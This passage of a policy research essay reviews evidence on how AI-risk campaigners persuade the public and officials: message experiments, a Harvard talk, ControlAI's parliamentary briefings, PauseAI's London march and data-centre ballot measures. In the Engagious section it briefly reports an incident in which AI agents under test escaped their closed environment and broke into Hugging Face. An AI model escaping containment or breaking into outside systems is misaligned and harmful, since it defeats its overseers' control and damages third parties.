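The American and British studies used different methods but agree that extinction is a weak message for broad appeal, which is the firmest finding in this research. They agree less about which subject should replace extinction. Jobs came first in the American test but scored only 58 in the British one, where the environment came first. The American test included no environmental messages, so a British campaign that copied its ranking would have missed its strongest subject.

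### When people hear the argument out

Critics have long said that presenting AI as an extinction risk distracts people from harms that are already happening. In 2024, Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). They randomly assigned participants to read five headlines with short introductions about existential risks, immediate risks or AI's benefits. A control group saw no headlines.

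In the first experiment, people who read headlines about existential risk rated AI's capability to cause catastrophe 0.28 points higher on a five-point scale than the control group did. In the third, the difference was 0.25 points. These shifts are small, but participants read only five headlines. Concern about immediate harms did not fall consistently. The only hint that existential risk distracts people from immediate harms came in the second experiment, where similar headlines lowered ratings of the impact of those harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and it did not reappear when the researchers repeated the measure with 4,800 people.

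Campaigners who talk about extinction probably don't make the public care less about bias or lost jobs, but they may still distract officials and funders. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, points out that individual survey answers don't show what happens to institutional agendas, money and regulators' attention.

Longer texts about AI's dangers may reduce people's confidence that testing can make AI safe. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes opinions, and found little sign that it does. To check that a text could change opinions at all, they also gave 100 Americans a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three articles on catastrophic risks and major harms, and analysed the 97 who passed a reading test. These readers came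 to see AI's effect on society as more negative, and the data were about 147,000 times more likely if opinion had shifted than if it had not. They also became less confident that testing could make AI safe. The result was inconclusive on whether humans might lose control of AI.

This should worry anyone who campaigns for mandatory testing, because frightened readers may decide that tests are useless and then either demand a halt or give up. But the researchers asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, always in the same order, so the questions may account for some of the change. The finding about AI's overall effect is more reliable because they asked about it in the same words both times.

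The most direct test of the full extinction argument took place at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes, then discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin for 35 minutes and took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 of the roughly 180 people present gave before and after. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies went on largely unimpeded rose from 50% to 70%.

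That jump makes the change look larger than it was, because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved up by one, from 40–60% to 60–80%. The average estimate rose by about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Fifty-four people gave the same answer twice, 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it. Newcomers moved most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, whereas none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs and two lowered it. The audience had come to hear about extinction and already put its probability at about 50% on average, so the event is better evidence about recruiting people who are already interested than about persuading the general public.

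These results are compatible with the poor scores of messages about extinction in the message contests, because an argument can impress people who finish it and still lose to others when people choose what to pay attention to.

### Who says it, and what has just happened

In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave 2,142 Americans a positive message, a negative message or no message about AI and the environment, and randomly attributed each message to a scientist or a journalist. The content of the message mattered a great deal, but of the many outcomes measured, its source affected only how much people wanted an AI-enabled fridge. Scientists and journalists are both outsiders reporting on a subject, so a union official or a bereaved parent might have a different effect.

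Warnings from AI executives seem to persuade only some people. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women held in July and August. In a dial test, participants usually turn a dial as they listen to show which sentences please or annoy them. In July, participants heard that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. A former teacher in Lancashire, quoted in Diffusion.Au's *UK AI Compass*, said "It's for those people up there, it's not for us", which hints at one reason why the industry's leaders make poor messengers.

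People who have left the companies may do better. Jeffrey Ladish, a security engineer who quit Anthropic in 2022, spoke at a gathering in the San Francisco Bay Area about how to explain AI catastrophe to ordinary people (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Trippenbach and colleagues prefer messengers whom voters know personally, and cite research going back to the 1940s in which voters took their views from people they knew. *Messages frames and messengers*, a proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls for an organisation to train such trusted messengers, as the charity Climate Outreach does in Britain. It presents the idea as a set of guesses to check. Researchers could check them cheaply with Brodeur and colleagues' method, by attributing the same text to a nurse, a pastor and a former lab employee.

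In its second round, Engagious replaced the executives with the story of a July 2026 incident, in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engagious reports that the story had a sizeable persuasive effect and that participants stopped dismissing future dangers as fearmongering. This fits the idea that disbelief, more than fear of death, keeps people from taking AI risk seriously. The firm recommends a script that starts with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, then covers the Hugging Face attack, then catastrophe, and ends with specific laws.

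The evidence for this script is thin. Engagious gives no sample sizes or scores, and it changed other things between rounds. For the August script, it added an admission that AI risk sounds like Hollywood and replaced a weak claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising. Any of these changes could have helped. The story of a break-in during a test is also limited as proof that AI could kill everyone, since it shows only that a company can lose control of its agents for a time.

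Weeks after the incident became public, most participants had never heard of it. Events may be persuasive, but campaigners apparently have to tell people about them. News of the death of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager whose family blamed a chatbot, did reach people without such help. Trippenbach and colleagues found that Google searches for "AI suicide" rose sharply in August 2025 and that searches for "AI regulation" rose with them, which had not happened after the 2023 statement on extinction. The news can also change which message works best, so a ranking from October 2025 may already be out of date. During Social Change Lab's trial, people's written answers expressed much more anger about child safety in the week when a scandal over sexualised images from the chatbot Grok peaked.

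### What a survey leaves out

The experiments differ in how well they isolate the effect of a message, and in whether anyone had to do anything.

| Experiment | What the researchers compared | Did they test a real action? |
|---|---|---|
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Messages with each other | No |
| Social Change Lab | Harms with each other | Yes, a petition |
| Hoes and Gilardi | Readers with a random group that saw no headlines | They offered a petition, but base their conclusions on ratings |
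| Hou and colleagues, Doomsday packet | The same readers before and after | No |
| Kestin and Soares | The same audience before and after | No |
| Brodeur and colleagues | Readers with a random group that saw no message | No |
| Engagious | A July script with an August script | No |

Before-and-after comparisons are weak evidence because people can guess which answers the researcher wants. At Harvard, people answered questions, heard an eloquent speaker tell them they might die, and answered the same questions again minutes later. A control group that heard a talk on another subject would have shown how much of the change came from the argument.

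Most of these experiments also required participants to pay attention. Hou and colleagues paid participants $16.50 for about 40 minutes' work and excluded anyone who failed the reading test. A person scrolling past an advertisement looks at it for a second or two. The experiments can't show whether such brief attention would make messages about extinction less effective relative to other messages, because the argument takes longer to make, or more effective, because the headline is more startling.

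These studies also show little about how long the changes last. The effects of political messages tend to fade within weeks, and Kestin and Soares measured theirs on the same evening. A campaign needs the changes to last for months, until the election, and by then people will also have heard the other side. Engagious tested an optimistic script about AI's benefits, and participants didn't believe its claims about health, food and the economy. But the industry would probably choose better arguments. Some conservative men in the groups raised one themselves, that regulating American companies would leave China unconstrained.

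The gap between what people say and what they do is the hardest to close. According to LSE's *How climate movements can use social media*, people said that gentle, polite messages would motivate them. But *Tell don't ask* (Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters, 2026), a randomised trial with Extinction Rebellion on more than 350,000 Facebook users, found that urgent messages about local floods, with an instruction to act, worked better. Trippenbach and colleagues also asked people to predict what would move them, the kind of prediction that proved wrong in the climate case. Even so, local flooding is a concrete danger, so the climate result isn't evidence that abstract messages about extinction would work.

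Changing someone's attitude may not change their behaviour. In two experiments with 14,779 people, chatbots raised the share who signed real petitions by 19.7 percentage points, but the researchers found no sign that changes in attitude and behaviour went together. Researchers can measure action directly, as Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) did when they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy about AI and jobs and tracked signatures on Change.org, though signatures are much easier to get than votes.

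### Whether anger over jobs leads to laws on AI risk

For the strategy of starting with immediate harms to work, someone worried about jobs has to become worried about AI more generally, then support laws on dangerous systems, and then care enough to object when a politician offers a narrower law.

Brodeur and colleagues have the best evidence that worry about one harm spreads to AI as a whole. Their negative message covered only energy use and emissions, but it made people 10.5 points more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity, on a scale from −100 to 100. It also raised support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by 5.4 points. Its effects on what people expected for their own lives and work were smaller and less reliable. The broader pessimism is encouraging for anyone hoping to turn concern about one harm into concern about others, but people can be pessimistic about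 AI's effect on humanity without wanting the government to test models for loss of control.

A survey of 14,239 people in seven countries supports this. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked them to choose between pairs of hypothetical regulatory plans. Respondents chose plans that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than plans that put innovation first. The preference was stronger among people who thought AI risky and expected it to affect them personally, and it was about the same for AI in workplaces, policing and war. Worrying about their own jobs may therefore lead people to favor safety in other areas too. Or these people may simply worry about everything, in which case making more people worry about jobs would not increase support for safety elsewhere.

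Participants in Engagious's focus groups supported six policies, including government tests of AI systems and a way to shut them off in a crisis, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Large majorities in the AI Policy Institute's polls also agree with such measures. If people already approve of these laws, a campaign has little need to persuade them that AI could cause human extinction. It needs them to insist on the laws when legislators would rather pass something easier, and approval in a focus group is not evidence that they will.

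There are reasons to doubt that they would insist. Leicht argues that most support for regulating AI doesn't come from safety arguments. Social Change Lab, writing in Waging Nonviolence (2025), described protests over particular AI harms as scattered and local, with little connection to the larger risks. The legislation that followed the chatbot suicides has been narrow so far. California's SB 243 regulates companion chatbots, and Senators Hawley and Blumenthal proposed to ban them for minors. Neither would restrain a company training a system it could not control.

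People who hope that campaigns about present harms will lead to regulation of dangerous AI models have a British precedent. After 14-year-old Molly Russell died, her father's campaign about what Instagram had shown her helped bring about the Online Safety Act, and ministers have since added new offences and extended the law to chatbots. The law has expanded well beyond the harm that first prompted it, though only within online safety. A regulator with power over harmful content has some of the skills and powers needed to inspect dangerous models, but someone would still have to persuade Parliament to give it that job.

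On 28 February 2026, PauseAI, Pull the Plug and Mad Youth Organise tried the joined approach by marching together through London. Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) describes people with various complaints about AI jointly calling for a pause. It reports thousands of marchers, while another account put the number at around 300. People who march together may still keep their separate concerns.

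An experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would randomly assign people to one of four texts:

- a neutral text about something else
- a text about jobs or children only
- a text about extinction only
- a text that leads from jobs or children to extinction.

Participants should be free to stop reading, so that boring texts score worse. Four weeks later, after everyone has read the industry's best reply, the researchers would offer each person a choice of real petitions to sign. One would call for protections for workers and children, and the other for power to block the release of dangerous models, with a statement of the possible downsides. If people who read only about jobs sign the petition on dangerous models no more often than people who read the neutral text, reading about jobs has not built support for controlling those models. If people who read the joined text sign that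 petition more often than those who read only about jobs, and the joined text loses fewer readers than the text about extinction, campaigns should use the joined text.

If 25% of the neutral group signed, detecting a rise to 29% would take about 1,930 people in each group. Assuming that four in ten drop out before the follow-up, the researchers would need to recruit about 12,900 people in total. Social Change Lab's proposal budgeted $13,175 to recruit about 1,600 participants. The 1,600 could be the total for its two planned studies or the number in each, so it budgeted about $8 or $4 per person. At those rates, the first round would cost about $106,000 or $53,000. Even the higher figure is about a thousandth of the $100 million that Leading the Future started with.

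## Pressing officials between elections

Few officials can afford to poll their own district on AI. They infer what voters want from the people who write, visit, march and turn up at hearings, and those people are rarely typical. Campaigners who press officials between elections are trying to change what officials think voters want. They also show how much effort people will make over an issue, since spending an evening at a planning hearing takes more effort than answering a pollster.

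| Tactic | Main cost | Whom it reaches | What would show that it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, emails and calls | Minutes per sender | Staff, who pass on a count or a few examples | Officials who got them vote differently from similar officials who did not |
| Meetings | Hours of a trained adviser's time | One official or aide | The official later takes a risk, such as defying the party |
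| Petitions | Seconds per signer | The press, and officials whose own constituents signed | An official body has to respond, or signers go on to do more |
| Protests | A day per marcher | Mostly people who see the news coverage | Officials who saw it give the issue more weight than those who did not |
| Open letters | Weeks of approaching well-known people | Journalists, ministers and advisers | Officials cite the letter for a decision they had resisted |
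| Local hearings | An evening per resident | The councillors who will decide | The council rejects or changes the project |
| Ballot measures | Collecting signatures, legal drafting and a campaign | Every voter in the town | The measure passes and changes what gets built |

Campaigns can easily count the emails they sent and the officials they met. Measuring whether this changed what officials did is harder, because an official who acts after a meeting may have meant to act anyway. Political scientists have dealt with this by choosing at random which legislators hear from the public.

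### What experiments on legislators found

Politicians misjudge their voters. Broockman and Skovron (2018), in *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*, surveyed 3,765 American state politicians in 2012 and 2014 and compared their guesses about constituents' views on nine issues with estimates of those views. Politicians of both parties thought their constituents were more conservative than they were, and Republicans made the larger error. In an early version of the paper, conservative politicians' guesses were off by more than 20 percentage points on average. Broockman and Skovron suspect the bias arose partly because Republican citizens were especially likely to contact legislators in those years.

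Accurate information about constituents' opinions can change how legislators vote. In 2008, Butler and Nickerson surveyed 10,690 people in New Mexico about spending proposals due before a special session of the state legislature. They sent a random half of the legislators the results for their own districts. *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (2011) reports that these legislators were much more likely to vote in line with local opinion than those who received nothing. The estimate of the effect's size is imprecise because each group had only a few dozen legislators.

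Legislators also have to look at the information. Kalla and Porter invited 2,346 legislators to use an online dashboard of their constituents' opinions (*Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, 2021). Only 11% opened it, and those who did were no better at judging what their constituents thought. New Mexico's legislators had received a few figures about a vote they were about to cast, which may explain the difference. An AI campaign with a national poll would do better to send each legislator one local figure in the week of a vote.

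Messages from constituents have had measurable effects too. For *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?*, Bergan (2009) worked with groups supporting a smoke-free workplace bill in New Hampshire and randomly assigned which state legislators their supporters would email. The emails raised support for the bill by roughly 20 percentage points. *Call Your Legislator* (Bergan and Cole, 2015) reports a similar experiment with phone calls about an anti-bullying bill in Michigan, which found an effect of about 12 points. But Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer later ran four field experiments on lobbying in two state legislatures and found no effect in any of them.

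The positive results come from easy conditions. Each of the 400 members of New Hampshire's House represents only a few thousand people and has almost no staff, so a handful of emails stands out. A member of Congress represents about 760,000 people and already receives many form letters. Neither bill faced an opponent with anything like Leading the Future's $100 million. The experiments give a campaigner some reason to organise real constituents around a named state bill shortly before a vote, but they are weak evidence of what the same emails would do in Congress.

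The closest evidence on protests comes from Belgium. In *Demonstrating Power* (2017), Wouters and Walgrave showed national and regional politicians television news reports of a demonstration, varying how respectable, united, numerous and committed the marchers seemed. Numbers and unity had the largest effects on how important the politicians thought the issue was, what position they took and what they said they would do. The politicians answered right after watching, and nobody checked whether they later did what they had said.

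*Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam and colleagues, 2013) studied the Tea Party's tax-day rallies of April 2009 by comparing places where it rained with places where it stayed dry and more people came. Republicans won more votes in the dry places in 2010, and incumbents facing larger protests voted more conservatively in Congress. However, the Tea Party could build on an existing party, which AI campaigners don't have.

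### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI relies mostly on meetings. It had no contacts in Parliament when it began sending cold emails to British parliamentarians at the end of 2024. An adviser who gets a meeting explains why experts fear that superintelligence could cause human extinction and asks the member to sign a public statement. ControlAI then suggests further steps to members who sign, such as speaking in a debate or proposing an amendment.

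The fullest account is *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, by lgonza and a co-author. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, which works with ControlAI and which some ControlAI staff helped found. They declare this conflict of interest. They report 125 supporters by 5 May 2026. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. At the end of July, Fortune (2026) reported more than 125, so growth may have slowed, or the count may have been out of date.

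About three of ControlAI's 9 to 15 staff did this work. Over sixteen months, their time was equivalent to four years of one adviser's work. They gained about 31 signatures per adviser per year, not counting colleagues' work or advertising. Of the politicians who did not already support the campaign before a meeting, 48.5% signed afterwards. At that rate, 160 meetings would produce at most 78 signatures. ControlAI held somewhat more than 160, but the rate still implies that perhaps a third of its supporters signed by email or before the meeting began, and some of them probably needed little persuading.

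Signing commits a member to less than the campaign's name suggests. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* has three parts:

- Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.
- Specialised AI brings benefits, but superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security.
- Britain can secure the benefits and reduce the risks by keeping its promise of binding rules for the most powerful systems.

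In the first part, signers report what other people have said, and in the third they ask the government to do what it had already promised. Only the second part commits them to a view that others could dispute. The statement mentions no bill, date or ban. Members of the public can sign a much blunter text, ControlAI's *Sign our open statement*, to demand immediate rules that prevent the development of dangerous models. It has over 200,000 signatures.

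A harder request followed on 8 September 2026, when the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to prohibit superintelligence in Britain. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation*, the bill defines superintelligence as AI that could damage national security by getting round or disabling the authorities. It would also restrict the "precursors" needed to build superintelligence. Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill. That is strong support compared with the 93 Westminster signatories of the softer statement, though the lists may not overlap completely. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach.

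Bills from individual MPs seldom become law without government support. According to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, this bill was unlikely to go much further than its second reading, due on 13 November. Such a bill can still force ministers to state a position, and it gives supporters a text to use if the government changes its mind.

### How fast is fast?

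lgonza and the co-author call ControlAI's campaign one of the quickest in recent British politics. They compare it with eight others, including Zero Hour, which seeks a climate and nature law, and the People's Pledge, which sought a referendum on the European Union. Their figures look different when only MPs count, and MPs are the members who can bring down a government.

| Campaign | Parliamentarians gained per year | MPs gained per year |
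|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, 16 months | 94 | About 35 |
| Zero Hour, 5½ years | 45 | 35 |
| People's Pledge, 12 months | 87 | 87 |

By this measure ControlAI matched Zero Hour and was much slower than the People's Pledge. But ControlAI had a harder subject, which it had to explain from the beginning. Climate change and Europe had been in the news for decades, and a YouGov poll had found 61% support for a referendum before the People's Pledge began.

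This rapid progress has not produced a law, but the comparison campaign, Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, did. After it began in May 2005, about 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, 412 MPs signed a parliamentary motion, and the government included a climate bill in its programme within 18 months. The campaign had more than a hundred allied organisations and at least three times as many parliamentary staff as ControlAI. Signing a motion is easy, but an MP who receives hundreds of letters on a subject has a reason to care whether the government acts on it.

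ControlAI's British subscribers have also sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, which lgonza and the co-author credit with about 5 to 10 signatures, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. That is a much lower rate than the one signature for every two persuadable politicians met. But emails cost ControlAI very little and may make a later meeting easier to get.

Ministers control most British policy on AI, and ControlAI seldom reaches them. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, ministers recorded at least 530 meetings about AI with the industry and its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. At the science and technology department, industry voices outnumbered all others by 8.7 to 1. Broockman and Skovron suspect that contact shapes what politicians believe about the public, and these ministers have been hearing from an unrepresentative sample of it.

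Then, at the end of November 2026, Burnham called for international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. He set up a cabinet committee on AI and promised to put AI safety at the top of Britain's G20 agenda. ControlAI had briefed the prime minister's office and spent two years raising loss of control with Parliament, so it can claim some credit. But 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* attributes his alarm to talks with the AI Security Institute and the heads of AI companies, and mentions a recent attack on the benefits department. He did not adopt the ban. Most likely, events and official advisers prompted him to act, and ControlAI's work meant fewer MPs found the subject strange when he raised it.

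The same month, a Commons committee called for an AI Safety and Security Bill and for a regulator that could pause high-risk training. The committee drew on hearings with developers and former employees, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. ControlAI could learn more about its own influence on parliamentarians by choosing at random which ones to meet first, since it cannot meet them all at once. It could then compare what the early and late groups say and do before the late group's meetings.

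### PauseAI's march

PauseAI's largest protest was the joint march through London on 28 February 2026, which drew about 300 people by the lower of the two published estimates. Its organisers called it a major step forward, which it may have been for a group founded in 2023. But the march was weak on size and unity, the two features that persuade politicians according to Wouters and Walgrave. Three hundred people is a small crowd for London, and marchers with different complaints about AI can look less united than marchers who share one.

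The march also was not tied to a particular decision, so an official who found it persuasive had no vote to cast that week, and PauseAI had no result to look for afterwards. PauseAI can reasonably hope for smaller gains that it could count, such as press coverage and new members who later write to their MPs.

Some activists believe that a group with extreme demands makes moderate groups look reasonable. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, found this effect when the radical group used radical tactics, but not when it only had a radical agenda. PauseAI makes drastic demands but obeys the law, so the finding suggests that its marches do little to increase support for ControlAI.

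### Data centres on the ballot

Opponents of data centres have organised on a larger scale. By one tally, more than 800 local groups in 49 states were campaigning against projects in 2026. Opposition held up over $156 billion of planned construction in 2025 and another $130 billion in the first three months of 2026. Residents of one small Pennsylvania town stopped a project after a petition gathered over 1,800 signatures, six times the number of people who marched in London.

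On 3 November 2026 voters took the side against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot contests, according to Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, published by Ballotpedia, which tracks American elections. The 40 results were a mixture:

- 17 full or partial bans on data centres
- 3 six-month pauses, all in Maine
- 5 other new rules, on zoning, voter approval and financial guarantees
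- 6 refusals of rezonings or other steps that would have helped particular sites or developers
- 9 advisory votes with no legal force.

Other outlets published different totals. Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* reports 44 results against data centres and one in favour, citing a count by the consultancy Redbud (which it calls Rosebud). Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) started from Ballotpedia's list and added measures from county offices and local news, which probably explains the extra four. NDTV Profit's figure of 43 cities matches neither count. Ballotpedia's 40 results cover at most 36 places, because four came from the town of Wilmington and two from Adams County, both in Ohio. Forty of 41 measures is the safest figure because Ballotpedia lists each one, and every count shows the industry winning only once.

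That one win was in Harwood, North Dakota, where residents voted 325 to 105 against stricter reviews of large developments. The industry won again on 1 December in Clarksville, Arkansas, where about 65% of some 1,006 voters approved two bond measures for a $6.6 billion data centre (Arkansas Advocate, *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*, 2026). Up to mid-November, 46 of 47 measures had gone against data centres, according to McCauley's *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (2026). Clarksville's two measures brought the year's total to 46 of 49, with two more towns due to vote later in December.

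Both towns voted too late to stop construction. Greenwood (2026) noted in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* that Harwood's measure would not have applied to the project already under way. Clarksville voted on financing for a site where work had already begun. The mayor and the chamber of commerce campaigned against Harwood's measure, and in Clarksville the developer had given $150,000 to the schools. Opponents in Clarksville had gathered 425 signatures for each referendum, but only about 350 people voted with them, which gives officials good reason to discount petitions.

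### Why these campaigns drew more people

Nazzaro and Frazin point out in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that a data centre is one of the few parts of the AI industry that people can see. Residents can visit a town that already has one and listen to the noise, rather than having to trust a forecast.

The decision is also made locally, by councillors who live nearby and have to approve a particular site on a particular evening. In Harwood, Michael Swartz needed 40 signatures to put his measure on the ballot and collected 91 in three days, according to Thornton and Ford in *Only one town out of dozens voted in favor of data centres*. That was more than a tenth of the town's roughly 800 residents. Someone who attends a hearing there can see that one more person makes a difference. People worried about superintelligence have no such hearing to attend, and those who will decide may be in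 a company office or another country.

Residents who want to stop a project need only one refusal, and they get most of the benefit if they succeed. People who help prevent a global catastrophe will probably never learn whether their efforts mattered, and they share the benefit with eight billion people, most of whom did nothing to help.

These advantages were enough for residents to beat well-funded opponents. An activist group quoted in Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) says industry and its allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1. The group has an interest in the figure, and Capital B does not show how the group calculated it, but residents clearly did not win by spending more.

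### Whether stopping a building constrains AI

Training the most capable models takes enormous computing power, so if local opposition made that power scarce everywhere, it would slow the whole industry and give safety researchers and legislators more time. So far, opposition seems to have moved or delayed only a small part of that computing power. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* says that more than 300 local bans had delayed only three developments, totalling 2.3 gigawatts, while companies expected to open 38 gigawatts by 2027. The article gives no source for these figures, and they are hard to reconcile with the billions of dollars in stalled projects, unless objections and lawsuits stalled most of those projects rather than formal bans. If the figures are right, the delayed capacity was equal to about 6% of what companies expected to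 open.

The new rules also have gaps. According to the National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot*, several apply only to sites above a threshold such as 25 megawatts, and state law often protects projects that already have approval. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have been looking for sites of 20 to 30 megawatts while their largest sites face delays. Bans may also strengthen the companies that built first, because scarcity makes existing data centres more valuable.

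Developers can respond to a data center ban by building elsewhere. In WVXU's *Ohio's midterm elections pushed back on data centers* (2026), the industry's lobbyist in Ohio said he hoped bans would not push companies into other states. A statewide moratorium, which the next governor of Texas has promised, would be harder to avoid than a ban in a small town. But a company could still build abroad, where it would be harder for American regulators to inspect its models.

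The concessions the industry has offered also concern the data centres themselves. After the election, a group of developers pledged to pay for their own power, use less water and create local jobs. Bonatesta lists no measure that sets conditions on what a company may train inside a data centre, and a town council would struggle to enforce one.

A government could still use data centres to control dangerous AI, because an advanced model has to run somewhere. In March 2026 Sobel proposed an amendment, written with ControlAI's help and supported by 11 MPs, that would have let a British minister order a data centre or AI system to shut down in an emergency. That power would be directly relevant to loss of control and would not require a ban on building data centres. The government later rejected a "kill switch". Even if it had agreed, the order would have had no force over a model running in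 another country, such as the United States.

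## Judging whether public concern changes the law

Large majorities in several countries want stronger rules on AI, but most of those countries have few binding ones. Campaigners conclude that officials ignore the public, while sceptics conclude that poll answers matter little. Political scientists have spent decades studying responsiveness, which is how much policy changes when public opinion does. Their best-known result is discouraging for anyone hoping to win laws by raising public concern, but later work has weakened it.

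### Do average citizens have any influence?

Gilens and Page (2014), in *Testing Theories of American Politics*, examined 1,779 policy changes that pollsters asked Americans about between 1981 and 2002. For each one they estimated support among people on middle incomes and among people at the 90th percentile, whose households received about $146,000 a year. They then checked whether the federal government made the change within four years. They also recorded which powerful interest groups took sides, and combined the counts:

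Group alignment = ln(F + 1) − ln(O + 1)

F is the number of groups in favour and O the number opposed, with a group that has a mild position counting as half. Because of the logarithms, the first groups on a side count more than later ones. A first strong supporter moves the index by 0.69 and a second by 0.41.

Gilens and Page found that the views of average citizens, the affluent and interest groups each predicted policy on their own. In a model with all three, the coefficient for average citizens fell from 0.64 to 0.03, while those for the affluent and interest groups stayed high, at 0.76 and 0.56. With the other two held neutral, a proposal had roughly a 30% chance of adoption whether few or most average citizens wanted it. Raising support among the affluent from one in five to four in five raised that chance from 18% to 45%. If this is right, campaigns that change only average voters'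 minds about AI will have little or no effect on policy.

The main difficulty is that average citizens and the affluent usually want the same policies. Their preferences correlated at 0.78 even after Gilens and Page corrected for survey error, which makes it hard to estimate each group's influence separately. Bashir (2015) tested the method on simulated data in which the true coefficient for average citizens was about 0.4, more than half that of the affluent. The method still estimated it at roughly zero in over 20% of trials.

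Other critics counted how often each group got its way. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) found that majorities of the middle and the rich agreed on about nine in ten of the same policies. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle 47%. Branham had already told a conference of pollsters that the dramatic claims were probably wrong, as Reason reported in *No, the U.S. Is Not an Oligarchy*. These counts don't measure influence, however. Bashir also found that the two groups won about equally often, but notes that average citizens tended to prefer the status quo when they disagreed with the affluent. They therefore won some of the time just because Congress did nothing.

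The newest criticism concerns an earlier step in Gilens's work, in which he looked only at policies where support differed by more than 10 points between income groups. That seems a sensible way to separate the groups, but it can hide influence that exists. A reader gave a simple example under a blog post by the statistician Andrew Gelman, *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires…”* (2026). Suppose that officials give rich and poor equal weight:

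| Policy | Poor people in favour | Rich people in favour | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| B | 30% | 70% | 50% |
| C | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| D | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Someone who studied only B and C would see support among the poor rise from 30% to 70% while the chance of adoption stayed the same. They would conclude that officials ignore the poor, even though the poor have half the influence.

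Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, argues that something like this happened in Gilens's data. He concludes that the data can't show which income group officials follow, but do show that policy follows the public as a whole, even after he accounts for the positions of business and mass-membership groups. Gelman accepts the statistical point but doubts that it changes the politics much, because proposals still pass more often when the affluent like them more than other people do.

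Researchers also dispute how much this advantage matters. In *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*, Gilens objected to the idea that average citizens do well enough when their wishes happen to match those of the rich. He calculated that the affluent were twice as likely to get policies they strongly favoured. In *Reconsidering the Middle*, Enns (2015) replied that this result came from 5.1% of the cases, and that equal treatment would have changed about 20 outcomes in more than two decades.

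The argument over income groups matters less for AI, because the well-off and other people are on the same side of the basic question. In their seven-country experiment, Lundgren and Tallberg compared people who had high incomes, degrees and professional or managerial jobs with everyone else. This elite had a weaker preference for safety over innovation, but a stronger preference for government authority over company authority. Officials who listened only to the well-off would therefore still hear a demand for rules. The finding about interest groups is more relevant, since the AI companies are far richer than anyone at the 90th percentile, though none of these surveys can measure the influence of a donor who gives $25 million.

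### When opinion counts for more

*The Impact of Public Opinion on Public Policy* (2003), a review of 30 studies by the sociologist Paul Burstein, found that opinion affected policy about three-quarters of the time that researchers looked for an effect, and that the effect was larger on issues the public cared about. Burstein later warned that such estimates are too high, because researchers mostly study the issues that pollsters ask about, and pollsters ask about the issues the public cares about. Most bills are never polled on. Pollsters now ask a good deal about AI bills, but almost never about their individual clauses.

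In *The Democratic Deficit in the States*, Lax and Phillips (2012) compared public opinion and law on 39 policies across the American states. States with more support for a policy were much more likely to have it. Yet policy matched what the majority wanted only about half the time, so a state's laws can respond to public opinion and still often differ from what most people want. Policy matched majority opinion more often on prominent issues and in states with professional legislatures. California and New York, which both have professional legislatures, passed laws on the most powerful AI models before Congress did.

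Success can also reduce demand. In *The Public as Thermostat* (1995), Christopher Wlezien proposed that people judge policy by the distance between what they want and what they think they have:

Demand for more = preferred level − current level

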